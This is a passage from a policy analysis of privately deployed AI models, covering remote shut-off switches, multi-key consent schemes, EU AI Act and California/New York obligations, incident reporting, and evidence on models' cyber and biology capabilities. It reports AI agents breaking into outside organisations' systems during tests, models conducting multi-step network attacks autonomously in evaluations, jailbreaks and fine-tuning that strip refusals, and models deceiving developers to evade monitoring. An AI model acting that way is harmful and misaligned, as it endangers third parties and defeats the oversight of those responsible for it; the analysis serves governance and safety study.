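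The same events also show how a switch can serve other purposes. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026) cites on-the-record comments by White House officials to Axios to argue that the real motive was an old political grudge. Techdirt is openly hostile to the decision, and officials could have had both a grudge and a genuine security concern. Either way, customers lost Fable 5 and could not tell which reason mattered more.

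Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reported that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that US rules could arbitrarily cut off their projects. Their complaint was mainly about the US government. Anthropic was able to switch off the models, but it could not safely ignore its own government's order to do so.

The disruption could have been much worse. Customers had used the two models for only a few days, so few can have built essential services on them, and they could presumably go back to older versions of Claude. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had relied on for a year would be more disruptive. The Pentagon planned to allow 180 days to remove a supplier it had just called an urgent danger, which suggests that replacing an established supplier can take months.

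### The market for sovereign AI

Companies that sell private deployment could offer these customers an alternative. "Sovereign AI" means systems under the control of the country or company that uses them. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the term used to refer mostly to governments but spread to businesses during 2026. For a company, sovereign AI might mean buying its own chips, building its own cloud or running open-weight models.

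Forlini attributes the interest mainly to worries about data, including the dispute over Anthropic's 30-day records, so the June withdrawal is only part of the explanation. Most of her sources also sell technology or advise companies on it. One of them, Rob Gregory of the security firm Optiv, acknowledged a drawback: "You're trading control for responsibility." Customers need more technical skill to run their own models, and may have to settle for weaker ones.

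Cohere has made sovereignty central to its expansion. On 16 September, it said it had signed an agreement to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, and described the result as the first "transatlantic sovereign AI solution". The combined company would keep the Cohere name, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and employ more than 1,000 people. Regulators still had to approve the deal. The companies had announced their plans in April, two months before Anthropic withdrew its models, so the withdrawal cannot have caused the merger, but it probably made their sales pitch more persuasive.

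Mistral made a similar pitch in October, when it presented Large 4 as a model customers could keep using during a security incident, whatever the developer decided.

"Sovereign" can describe two different protections. Suppose a German ministry rents a model on Cohere's servers. The ministry is less exposed to an order from the US government, but Cohere can still switch the model off, and a Canadian or German authority might be able to force Cohere to do so. If the ministry runs the model on its own servers, neither Cohere nor any foreign government can switch it off remotely. The ministry would still depend on Nvidia for chips. If the US restricted their supply, the ministry couldn't add or replace machines, but the ones it already had would keep running.

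### When a switch helps and when it hurts

A switch seems most useful when a developer discovers a fault that affects every copy of a model. Suppose 200 private customers have a model with a jailbreak that reliably produces instructions for a biological weapon. The developer asks them all to install a repair, and 180 do so within a week. The other 20 still have the dangerous version, including any that want the instructions. With a switch that works on customers' hardware, the developer could stop all 200 copies without reading anyone's prompts.

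A switch is less useful against one customer's misuse, because in private deployment the developer usually doesn't know about the misuse. If it heard a rumour that a customer was planning a cyberattack, it would have to either ignore the rumour or shut down an organisation that might be innocent. With its hosted models, Anthropic could look for evidence before it banned anyone.

The harm from switching off a model by mistake depends on what the model does. If a bank loses the assistant that summarises its loan files, staff can read the files themselves for a few days. If a hospital loses the model that sorts its emergency patients, or an electricity company loses the one that balances its grid, lives could be at risk if there is no backup. Customers can keep a second model ready, but it should come from a different developer, and preferably a different country, so that the same order is less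 likely to stop both.

Political pressure is the hardest problem because the developer may not be the one deciding whether to use the switch. In February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using it. In June, the government's export controls cut off other customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 too. Within four months, the same government had tried both to force Anthropic to supply its models and to restrict who could get them. A customer abroad that accepts a developer's switch therefore also accepts some risk from the developer's government, even if it trusts the developer.

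A switch also concentrates power that hackers could exploit. Anyone who stole the key that signs shut-off orders could disable every customer's model at once, including those used by competing banks or by hospitals in several countries. Private deployment normally avoids this risk because an attacker has to break into each customer's systems separately.

These dangers make it hard to justify a switch for every model, and a switch would be pointless for a model that anyone can download. The argument for one is much stronger when a model is confidential and could help someone cause mass harm. Even then, the developer shouldn't be able to use the switch over a late payment or a political disagreement.

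### Requiring more than one party's consent

One way to limit abuse is to require several parties to approve a shut-off. Banks do something similar when they require two employees to release a large payment. None of the companies discussed here is known to offer this safeguard for private AI models, but the cryptography exists. The protected hardware that can enforce a licence on a customer's premises could be set to accept a shut-off order only if enough keyholders had signed it.

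Suppose someone proposes one unjustified shut-off a year. Each keyholder has a 5% chance of agreeing to it, and a 90% chance of agreeing to a justified shut-off. If keyholders decide independently, the rules compare as follows.

| Who must agree | Chance per year of a wrongful shut-off | Chance that a justified shut-off goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | 5% | 90% |
| The developer and one other party | 0.25% | 81% |
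| Any two of three parties | 0.7% | 97% |

Requiring two parties to agree prevents most abuse but also blocks more of the shut-offs that are needed. Requiring any two of three parties to agree prevents more abuse than letting the developer decide alone, and it blocks fewer needed shut-offs. The percentages are invented, but two of three would still do better than the developer alone as long as each party is right more often than not.

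The calculation depends heavily on the keyholders being independent. If they were Anthropic, Amazon and a US agency, one order from the US government might compel all three. A better group might be the developer, the customer's national regulator and a technical body in a third country, because they would be harder to pressure together. They would probably also take longer to agree, which could matter in an attack that lasts only hours.

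There is little reason to give the customer one of the three keys, because a dishonest customer would never vote to shut down its own model and an honest one can unplug the machine without anyone's permission. Giving the customer a veto would be worse, since a dishonest customer could then block a shutdown when it is most needed.

An air-gapped system cannot receive a shut-off order, but it could have an expiring licence that any two of the three keyholders can renew. If a government forced the developer to refuse to renew it, the other two could keep a hospital's model running. If two keyholders judged the model too dangerous and refused to renew, it would stop when the licence ran out, which could be weeks later.

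The keyholders could also have milder options than a complete shutdown. The June jailbreak might have justified blocking only the subjects it exposed, or moving customers to an older model until Anthropic had a fix. Fable 5 already sent some suspicious requests to an older model. A customer would accept an occasional downgrade more readily than the loss of its only assistant.

The Pentagon negotiations show how badly a consent rule can work during a crisis. According to Michael, Anthropic offered in December 2025 to consider exceptions to its two bans, but the military would have had to call the company in real time to ask for one. Michael later described this as Anthropic demanding an "approval role" in operations. A hospital or an army would more likely agree to conditions settled in advance, such as a reproducible test showing that the model gives working instructions for a biological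 weapon. An older model would already be installed and ready to take over.

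## What does the law require of a developer that cannot see how its model is used?

Governments can also decide when a developer has to monitor or withdraw a model. The European Union has gone furthest with its AI Act, which applies to developers whether or not they can see their models in use. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break it. California and New York have narrower laws about catastrophic risk, and six companies have joined a voluntary agreement with the White House.

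### When a model poses systemic risk

The AI Act requires developers of all general-purpose models to follow rules on documentation and copyright. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (*Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

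A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, which may be before training begins. It can argue that the model is less capable than crossing the threshold implies. It cannot avoid the category by arguing that safeguards make the model safe, so Cohere's point about its customers' controls would not help it. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold to the category if it judges the model's abilities or impact to be equivalent to those of models in the category.

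Article 55 of the Act then requires the developer to:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The article makes no exception for a developer that has handed over the weights. The Commission expects developers to keep assessing and reducing risk throughout a model's life, including while customers are using it.

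#### Are Cohere, Mistral and IBM above the threshold?

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The table shows how much training data three models would need to reach the EU's threshold and California's, which is ten times as high.

| Model | Weights used per token | Tokens to reach 10^25 | Tokens to reach 10^26 |
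|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 41 billion (of 675 billion) | 41 trillion | 407 trillion |
| Cohere Command A+ | At most 218 billion | At least 7.6 trillion | At least 76 trillion |
| An IBM Granite model with 8 billion weights | 8 billion | 208 trillion | 2,083 trillion |

For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion. A Granite model of this size is far below the threshold. Large 3 is probably just below it, which fits Mistral's decision to classify it as an ordinary model. Command A+ is harder to judge. An ordinary training run would have put it above the threshold if it used all its weights for every token, but many models of its size use only a fraction of them at a time.

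None of the three companies appears to have publicly declared a model above the threshold. Mistral's Large 4 is the likeliest candidate.

The rules already matter for some models run on customers' premises, because the leading laboratories' models are in the category. In 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice named Claude 4 Opus, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. Google now offers Gemini on air-gapped machines, where Google cannot see any prompts.

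### Copying a model to a customer counts as selling it

The Act applies once a developer places a model on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines include a model "being copied onto a customer's own infrastructure" as an example of this. A developer therefore has the same duties for a private deployment as for an API. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

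Cohere is covered even though it is based in Toronto, because the Act applies to any company that supplies a model in the EU. A developer outside the EU usually has to appoint a representative there. If the developer sells a model to another company outside the EU, and that company builds the model into a product for the EU market, the developer is still responsible for the model unless it clearly excluded such use.

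Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from appointing a representative and from some of the documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk. Command A+, which has an Apache 2.0 licence, would probably qualify if it is below the systemic-risk threshold. Selling optional support alongside a free model does not cancel the exemption.

Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A bank could therefore be running an older model whose developer does not yet have to meet any of these duties.

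#### Customers who change the model

Under the Commission's test, a customer that fine-tunes a model can become legally responsible for the new version if it has significantly changed the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission treats a change as significant if the customer used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

The change that matters most for misuse would fall far below this guide's compute threshold. Suppose a customer removes a model's refusals by training it on 10 million tokens, and the model uses 100 billion weights per token. That takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18 operations. The threshold, a third of 10^25, is about 550,000 times as much. The Commission could still argue that removing the refusals significantly changed the systemic risk, since the compute figure is only indicative. Otherwise the original developer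 remains responsible for the altered model, and may never learn that the customer altered it.

### What the code of practice requires

Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Mistral among the signatories, and the Commission's list also includes Cohere and IBM. Signatories do not have to follow the chapter for ordinary models. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the chapter.

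Hosting makes a difference to five of the chapter's measures, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out in full.

#### Monitoring after release

Developers must gather information about a model after release to find out whether its risks are still acceptable. The chapter gives eleven examples of how to do this. Only one, privacy-preserving logging of the model's inputs and outputs, clearly requires data from the model in use. A developer with no access to its customers' systems could instead:

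- collect feedback from users and hold regular discussions with those affected;
- provide incident forms and an anonymous reporting channel;
- pay people who find flaws;
- search public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse;
- gather information about breaches of its usage restrictions.

Cohere could do all of this with a small team. It could also use its contracts to require a quarterly misuse report from each customer, covering how many requests the customer's filters blocked and on which subjects, without including any prompts. The code doesn't require such a clause, only "appropriate" monitoring, which it defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. A web form that no customer ever fills in would hardly meet that standard, but the AI Office would have to argue that.

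A developer that runs its own chatbot or agent must monitor the model inside that product, but it has no such duty for products that customers build. The law therefore requires more of developers with a better view of how their models are used, though they are also better able to comply.

The monitoring duty's end date also suits hosted deployment better, because the chapter defines this monitoring as lasting until the developer stops offering the model. When Cohere stops selling an old model to private customers, their copies may keep running for years after the duty ends.

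#### Access for outside evaluators

Developers must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also provide the model's written reasoning, if it produces any. They can offer access through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the weights. They may not block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases.

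A developer that sells only private copies can meet this duty by setting up its own copy for the evaluators. But their results will apply to the model as it left the developer. If a pharmaceutical company has fine-tuned its copy on unpublished research and connected it to laboratory software, nobody has tested that combination. The chapter tells developers to test models as customers are expected to use them, including with similar tools, but a developer can do this only if it knows what customers have built. A contract could require customers to describe their main tools and to let an evaluator test their version before they use it for sensitive work.

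#### Safeguards

The chapter requires safeguards that account for how the developer distributes the model and withstand attempts to get around them, including by fine-tuning. This is probably the most demanding measure for private deployment, because refusals that are adequate on the developer's own servers may not be enough when a customer can retrain the weights.

The chapter's examples include filtering the training data, which works wherever the model runs, and supplying tools that help others reduce the risk. The second example would cover Mistral's Shieldstral and IBM's Granite Guardian. Supplying a filter that customers may leave off could count towards compliance, but a developer would struggle to show that the filter had reduced the risk without knowing how many customers use it.

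If the risks of a released model become unacceptable, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. The Act's definition of a recall, written for AI systems, covers any measure that aims to get a product returned, taken out of service or disabled. Cohere could presumably comply with a recall order by writing to every customer to demand that they delete the model. The Commission can fine the developer, but not a customer that ignores the letter.

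#### Security of the weights

The list of security measures reads as if the weights never leave the developer's control. Under it, the developer should keep a register of every device that stores the weights, receive an alert if someone copies them to a machine it does not manage, encrypt them in storage, and use confidential computing where appropriate. The developer should also run background checks on employees and contractors with access to the weights.

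These requirements would be hard to meet with Cohere's containers, which customers can copy wherever they like. A developer could come closer to meeting them by registering each customer's servers, encrypting the weights and requiring the customer to vet its administrators. The chapter also allows alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The requirements would be easier to meet for the Claude models in AWS AI Factories, because AWS staff run the machines.

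Many private models would be exempt from these rules anyway, because the chapter excludes any model less capable than one whose weights are public. This exemption is reasonable, since a thief could download the better model instead. Each release of a strong open-weight model therefore reduces the number of confidential models that a developer has to guard.

#### Serious-incident reports

The deadline for a first report depends on the harm.

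| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting an incident starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer that hosts a model might discover this in its own logs within hours. One that supplies private copies may not find out for months, and its time limit doesn't start until it does. To limit this advantage, the chapter requires developers to look for incidents in police reports, the press and social media, and to tell customers how to report them.

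A contract can help the developer meet these deadlines by requiring customers to report incidents quickly, as Mistral's does within 48 hours. Under the code, the developer should then report the chain of events, the inputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed, to the best of its knowledge. A private customer has most of those facts, so the developer also needs a contractual right to them.

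The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model as "serious incidents", which goes beyond the Act's general definition. DLA Piper (2025) quotes that definition and criticises its terms as vague. A developer would probably have to report a leak like Miqu's within five days if the model posed systemic risk. After a near miss, such as a customer catching an employee halfway through designing a pathogen, the developer might have to update its risk assessment but would not have to file an incident report.

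### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, test models, and order developers to reduce risks or recall models. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Cohere and Mistral, 3% of reported revenue is less than €15 million, so the maximum fine for each is €15 million. For IBM, the maximum is close to $2 billion.

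The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, puts the number of recipients at more than 30. The Commission has not published the list, so it is unclear whether Cohere, Mistral or IBM is on it.

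OpenAI and Anthropic have had the most attention, after their agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying in October that the AI Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". A developer of private models would find it hard to answer a request about monitoring.

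By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It does not appear to have used its formal powers to fine anyone or recall a model. The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

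The EU has limited capacity to enforce the AI Act. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. The code's drafters had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. Uuk describes an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asking the EU to build the means to check. Checking is even harder when a model runs on a customer's own infrastructure.

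Incident reporting has already caused difficulty with companies that host their models. OpenAI did not file a formal report on the RubyGems security incident, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

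### What the Act asks of customers

Under the Act, an organisation that uses an AI system is a "deployer". Most of a deployer's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or help run critical infrastructure. The deployer of such a system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that finds a serious incident must immediately inform the supplier and the authorities.

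These duties are not yet in force. The EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 and for those built into regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). National authorities will do much of the enforcement, and by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was.

Even when the duties apply, the monitoring they require will not cover catastrophic misuse. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. If a bank uses a Cohere model to decide who gets a loan, it will have to monitor that system for errors and discrimination. But an employee who wanted attack code would ask the bank's general staff assistant, which runs on the same model and will usually not be classified as high-risk. A person who checks loan decisions for bias has no reason to read those requests.

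Some deployers will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. For a system that evaluates loan applications, this assessment should help protect applicants from unfair treatment. It does not address an employee who wants to attack a payments network, because that employee is not using the loan system.

Some deployers already have other duties, such as labelling deepfakes, which has been required since August 2026. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including some of the most sensitive private deployments.

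### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals more directly with catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

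The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that retraining counts towards the total. Developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year have further duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework.

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to someone else "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes private deployment. Before deploying a new model, a developer must publish a report on it, and a large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. Developers can meet these requirements without seeing how any customer uses the model.

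Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents cover harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control. They also cover a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer with no monitoring in its customers' systems is unlikely to discover such deception.

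As in the EU, the reporting deadline depends on what the developer knows. But SB 53 also requires the state to give the public a way to report, so a private customer can warn the state directly unless its contract forbids that.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's thresholds and approach to deployment, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois has gone further with a law that, according to Huxiu, covers the development of models as well as their release and relies partly on yearly outside audits.

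Cohere, Mistral and IBM are probably all outside the Californian and New York laws for now. IBM's revenue is far above the $500 million threshold, but its Granite models are too small to reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations. Mistral Large 3 would have needed roughly 400 trillion training tokens to reach it, and Cohere's Command A+ at least 76 trillion. Mistral has not published enough about Large 4 to rule out that it reached the training threshold. Mistral could pass the revenue threshold soon, but that alone would not bring it under either law.

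### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). These deadlines implement an accord that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The companies must choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027.

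Cohere, Mistral and IBM are not among the six. An auditor at Anthropic or OpenAI could check whether alerts from customers' systems lead to action. At a company that mainly sells private copies, the auditor would also need permission to visit customers, who have made no promise to the White House.

### A serious incident at a private customer

Suppose a German engineering company runs a Mistral model on its own servers in 2027, and Mistral has classified the model as posing systemic risk. An employee uses the company's internal assistant to write software that destroys the control computers of a regional electricity grid. Parts of the grid are out for a week, and some equipment is beyond repair.

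| Day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The employee | Attacks the grid |
| 1 | The grid operator | Warns the national authorities under the EU's cybersecurity rules |
| 8 | The engineering company | Finds the requests in its logs |
| 10 | The engineering company | Must have told Mistral, under its contract |
| 12 | Mistral | Must have sent the AI Office a first report |
| Every four weeks | Mistral | Updates the report until it has dealt with the incident |
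| Within 60 days of that | Mistral | Sends a final report |

If everyone obeys the rules, the AI Office learns of the model's role within four days after the company discovers it. The grid operator has to act much sooner, but it has only the malicious software, which is unlikely to show which model helped write it.

If the engineering company keeps no prompts, it may never connect the attack with its assistant, and so may never report it to the developer. The AI Act does not require the company to keep prompts, because a general assistant for staff is not a high-risk system.

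The company may also decide to say nothing. Only its contract with Mistral clearly requires it to report the model's role, and it could lose its licence by doing so. The AI Act does not require a report, for the same reason that it does not require the logs, and Mistral's terms bar the company from going to the AI Office voluntarily. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes channels the Commission has opened for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models, but these are for reporting violations by AI companies and are not well suited to a customer whose own employee broke the law.

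Once Mistral knows about the attack, it has more reason to report it, because the code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing and Mistral risks a fine if it hides a serious incident. It could still dispute how the incident is classified. If the operator restored the grid from backups within a day, the disruption would be serious but perhaps not irreversible, and the two-day deadline might not apply. Mistral might then treat the attack as a cybersecurity breach, with five days to report, or argue that a breach at another company is not "related to the model".

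Mistral would next need to see the employee's requests to work out how they got past the model's safeguards. Its terms entitle it to ask for them, but the engineering company might object that the logs contain its clients' secrets, or share the logs only after its lawyers have read them. The code requires Mistral to tell the AI Office what it is doing about the incident, but sets no deadline for warning other customers.

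If the company runs a Cohere model below the threshold, Article 55 does not require Cohere to tell the AI Office about the violation, even if the customer reports it to Cohere. The German authorities would investigate the attack as a crime and might find the requests when they seized the company's servers.

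## Are privately deployed models dangerous enough for the lost oversight to matter?

If the employee in the last example could have wrecked the grid just as easily without the model, Mistral's trouble in seeing the requests would make little difference. Private deployment adds to the risk of a deliberate catastrophe only if four premises hold:

1. The model gives material help towards a catastrophe, or could cause one by acting on its own.
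2. Someone with access would misuse it, or its safeguards would fail.
3. The customer would not notice in time.
4. No equally good route is open to the wrongdoer.

The fourth premise matters less for accidents. If an agent does harm that nobody intended, what a criminal could have downloaded elsewhere is irrelevant. The comparison should be with whatever the customer would have used instead of a private model.

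### What the models can do

Cohere, Mistral and IBM supply models of very different sizes. One of IBM's Granite models has 8 billion weights and Cohere's Command A+ has 218 billion. Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion, of which it uses 49 billion for each token. Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. If each chip averaged 10^15 operations a second, or about 40% of its peak, the training took:

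4,000 chips × 60 days × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

That is twice the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a fifth of California's threshold. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so Large 4 may have only just reached the EU's level. It probably did not reach California's.

Training compute is a poor measure of danger, though. The best public evidence comes from government tests of how well models carry out cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with a way into the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

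Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. By July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had finished too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that Kimi K3 finished in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

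Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits, the programs that turn a security flaw into an attack. The institutes gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. In 20 cases on average, the most capable models wrote an exploit that would let an attacker run any code, while Kimi K3 never did.

Frontier models have since moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route through it. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

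At that price, a group could make 1,000 attempts for $50,000. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. An attacker trying to bring down a national payments network would face active defenders and have to do far more than break into one company's network. These results make it very plausible that a model could materially help with a serious cyberattack, but they don't show that a model could cause a catastrophe alone.

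#### Where Large 4, Command A+ and Granite stand

Mistral planned to let government authorities test Large 4 before release, but no government institute appears to have published an evaluation of it. The nearest substitute is an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The index measures how well a model finds flaws in code, reproduces them and repairs them without breaking anything else.

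Mistral reports a score of 51% for Large 4, but its own chart puts two Chinese open-weight models higher, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. This appears to conflict with the claim by Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, that Large 4 is the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) quotes that claim and also reports that Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) found that Artificial Analysis's tests supported Mistral's cybersecurity claims but exposed weaknesses in programming. Large 4 is therefore probably among the stronger open models for cyber work, and some way behind the best closed ones.

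The institutes' comparisons of open models do not include Command A+ or Granite, so it is hard to compare either with the models that were tested. Their smaller size suggests that they are weaker, but size is not a reliable guide to capability. On Mistral's chart, GLM-5.3 Flash scored 50% and GLM-5.3 scored 36%, even though "Flash" usually denotes a smaller and cheaper version.

| Model | Can anyone download it? | Public evidence on cyber ability |
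|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite | Yes | Not in the institutes' comparisons |
| Cohere Command A+ | Yes | Not in the institutes' comparisons |
| Mistral Large 4 | Yes | 51% on an index of finding, reproducing and repairing flaws |
| Moonshot AI Kimi K3 | Yes | Finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | No | Finished the harder Zero Energy in 12 of 12 attempts, with safeguards off |

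#### Biology

There is much less evidence about biological weapons. The American institute CAISI put sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail. But CAISI measured only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave. A confident, detailed but wrong answer would have scored well, even though it could set a would-be attacker back by months.

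Uplift trials would be more informative, but Mistral and the other companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had not run any on their flagship models. An untested model might be harmless, or it might be quite useful to someone with laboratory training, so Cohere's claim that this research is immature, even if correct, does not show that its models are safe.

### Cohere's purchase of AISLE

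A customer may also receive something more capable than the model alone, because the developer may build the model into a more capable product. Cohere announced plans on 15 October 2026 to buy AISLE, whose autonomous systems find and repair previously unknown flaws in critical software. It completed the purchase by 13 November. When it announced the completion, Cohere stressed that organisations increasingly need AI that can work in private clouds, on their own premises and in air-gapped systems.

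AISLE's purpose is defensive, and customers have good reason to want it. But an attacker can use a newly found flaw until somebody repairs it. A bank that scans the open-source libraries on its own servers may find a flaw that affects thousands of other organisations that use the same libraries. An honest bank would tell the library's maintainers, but an intelligence agency might keep the flaw for its own use. If the agency ran the system on air-gapped machines, Cohere would have no way of knowing.

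Cohere wrote its safety framework 21 months before it completed the purchase. The framework rates malware as unlikely because enterprises control how staff use company systems. That reasoning does not apply well to a tool for finding security flaws, because the customer bought it for that purpose and would not find it odd if staff used it all day.

Cohere could reduce the risk by requiring customers to report flaws in shared software within a fixed time. It could also restrict the tool to code the customer owns, but this would exclude the open-source libraries that most need checking.

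AISLE may affect Cohere's language models too, because Stanislav Fort, one of AISLE's founders, is joining the group that researches and trains them. If this makes Command models better at finding flaws, a test of Command A+ from May 2026 would reveal little about its successors.

### Would anyone misuse them, and would refusals hold?

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major terrorist attack carried out with AI as a credible concern. This doesn't establish how likely one is. Very few employees of a bank or a hospital would try to kill large numbers of people. But skilled attackers do want strong models for hacking, as the espionage group that used Claude in 2025 showed, and some could reach a private model by stealing a password or posing as a customer.

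Such a person would first have to get past the model's refusals. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, more than any other open model it measured. But Kimi K3 refused 94% on the same test, and its safeguards still did not stop it from attempting exploits and attacks when the British and American institutes evaluated it.

CAISI saw a similar pattern with GLM-5.2, which refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose but never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks. A security team testing its own software might set the same tasks, so their wording gave little sign of malicious intent. A high refusal rate on openly malicious requests is therefore weak evidence that the model would refuse an attacker who doesn't state their purpose.

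A customer that can read the weights can also train the model to stop refusing requests, so private copies in ordinary containers are no safer in this respect than open-weight models. The built-in safeguards would probably not stop a competent person who wanted to misuse such a copy.

### How much time would the customer have?

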